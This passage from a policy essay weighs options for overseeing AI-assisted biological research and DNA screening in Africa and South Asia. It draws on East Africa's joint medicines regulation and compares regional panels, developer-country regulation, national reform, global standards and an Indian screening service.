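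Funding is a harder problem to solve. Foreign donors gave almost $25 million to East Africa's medicines programme and its partners between 2012 and 2017. Member states were supposed to take over a growing share of the cost, but they paid little of it. Later, the regulators of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda began paying for their own staff to join inspections, and the heads of agencies agreed to cover most meeting costs. A biosecurity panel would find it harder than a medicines regulator to charge fees, because its applicants would be universities rather than drug companies. It could keep its costs low by meeting online and paying specialists by the case. A charge on DNA imports might cover some of the rest, though it would have to be very small to avoid discouraging research.

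A shared system's strongest member might also come to control it. Tanzania employs about half of the factory inspectors at the seven East African regulators that took part in joint inspections. The EAC limits Tanzania's influence by giving each file to two regulators before all of them discuss it. It also divides the leadership, so Tanzania leads the assessment of medicines and Uganda leads inspections. A biosecurity panel could copy both rules.

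Countries with strong regulators may also do work for a regional body without getting a vote in it. *How to get meds to Africa faster — and safer* (Malan and Pretorius, 2023) reported that South Africa's regulator provided the online platform for the continental medicines pilot, but the country had no say in choosing the agency's head because it hadn't ratified the treaty. By December 2025, neither South Africa nor Nigeria was on the list of ratifying states. Both are among the nine African countries whose regulators have reached the third of WHO's four maturity levels, according to *Charting a new course*. The continental agency can still use their experts, but a biosecurity body would be unwise to rely on similar help from non-members.

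Scientists have good reason to fear another layer of approval. A cautious regional panel could delay a vaccine project in Dakar while a competitor in Boston carried on, and governments that dislike export controls would see the panel as a similar restriction. The rules should therefore send only a few kinds of project to the panel, set a deadline after which the local committee can decide without it, and let researchers appeal. The panel should also publish how many projects it delays and for how long. If delays are common and long, and the reviews rarely change an experiment, members should narrow the rules or close the panel.

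The last objection is that AI models and DNA suppliers are global, so a region is too small to govern them. This objection is largely right about closed models, which an African or Southeast Asian body can't inspect without the developer's consent. It is less convincing for buyers, importers, laboratories and universities within the region, which are all subject to some member's law. A regional body can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. But governments that want to change what a frontier model can do before its release should look beyond regional bodies for help.

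### Regulation where the models are built

The most direct alternative is to regulate AI developers in the countries where they build their models. NTI recommends that Southern governments press for risk assessments and comprehensive rules in those countries. A safeguard that a company adds before release protects people in Burundi even if Burundi adopts no measures of its own, so it avoids the problem of national uptake that has held back joint medicines reviews.

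For closed frontier models, this approach is clearly better than a regional system. Its weakness is that Southern governments can ask the United States or China to pass a law, but can't make them do it or stop a later government from repealing it. NTI also found that most wealthy countries' early AI strategies left out small, specialised models, a category that includes many biological design tools. A regional group could still help by asking for the same few things at every international meeting, which would cost very little.

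### Reform within national institutions

Masisi and colleagues make the best case for working through national institutions. They propose measures that require no new regulator: training key staff, adding AI to existing research and funding reviews, appointing a contact point for AI-assisted biology, and revising the rules based on evidence from reviews, purchases and incident reports.

A university committee in Kampala knows its laboratories, can visit them in an afternoon and can stop a project. It could start using a new form next month without waiting for Kenya to agree. People also know whom to blame if it makes a mistake.

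National reform works least well for the smallest countries, which can't justify a full-time specialist for a handful of difficult projects. It could also produce a different application form in every country, so a scientist with partners in four of them would have to answer four sets of questions. East Africa's experience with medicines suggests a sensible compromise, in which neighbours agree on one form but each reviews its own applications. Masisi and colleagues also see a role for regional bodies in writing model policies and helping countries learn from each other, so they treat national and regional work as compatible.

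### Global standards

Global rules would cover the whole market. *Without Global Governance, AI-Enabled Biodesign Tools Risk Dangerous Proliferation*, a position paper, calls for an international registry that classifies models by risk and for controlled access to the most capable ones. It also proposes an international reserve to ensure fair access during health emergencies. Vetted scientists in Dhaka and Toronto could then, in principle, use powerful tools on the same terms, and no country could attract customers with weaker rules.

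Medicine reviews provide some evidence for the global approach, since a regional assessment may add little where a trusted global one exists. East Africa's joint reviews were meant to concentrate on medicines for diseases such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. The organisers then realised that WHO already assessed most of those medicines, and that countries could register them fastest by relying on WHO's work. They shifted the regional reviews to cancer and blood pressure medicines that WHO's scheme didn't cover.

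But no such body assesses biological AI, and creating one would be difficult. The position paper compares its system to export controls, a poor model for winning over countries that have complained about those controls for decades. The proposed reserve answers part of their complaint, but only for emergencies. The paper's main concern is also sophisticated states, which could probably build their own design tools if a registry refused them access. Technical standards are a more modest and more promising goal. Countries can already adopt the international standard on DNA screening, and a regional body could help them apply it.

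### One capable state serving others

A country with enough specialists could also offer a service to others without waiting for regional consensus. Hindustan Times proposes that India do this for DNA screening, modelled on the low-cost public systems it built for digital identity and payments. Indian staff would help small suppliers and laboratories, "from Pune to Nairobi", to run free screening software. An outside body would check that the screening worked, and each approval would expire unless the supplier passed a new test. Buyers could see at once whether a supplier's approval was still valid.

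The proposal deals well with several weaknesses of free software. It includes people to call when an order gets stuck, published review times and a way to appeal. It also separates the agency that helps suppliers from the one that grades them. India would start with its own publicly funded research, so other governments could see whether the service worked before they signed up. India could then propose a minimum standard, help for poorer countries and mutual recognition of trusted assessments at the Biological Weapons Convention's review conference in 2027.

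An Indian service could start sooner than a regional system because one government can decide to pay for it. South Asia has the most to gain, since its regional body barely functions. However, Pakistan would be very unlikely to send its scientists' orders through an Indian system. Hindustan Times concedes that the service would be worth little unless foreign buyers and regulators accepted it.

The main danger of depending on an Indian screening service is that it could stop suddenly after an election or a diplomatic quarrel. India held back vaccine exports in 2021 when it needed the doses itself. Customers should ask for a year's notice of any closure, a copy of their own records and the right to run the software themselves. Kenya could then use the service while it trained a few people to take over.
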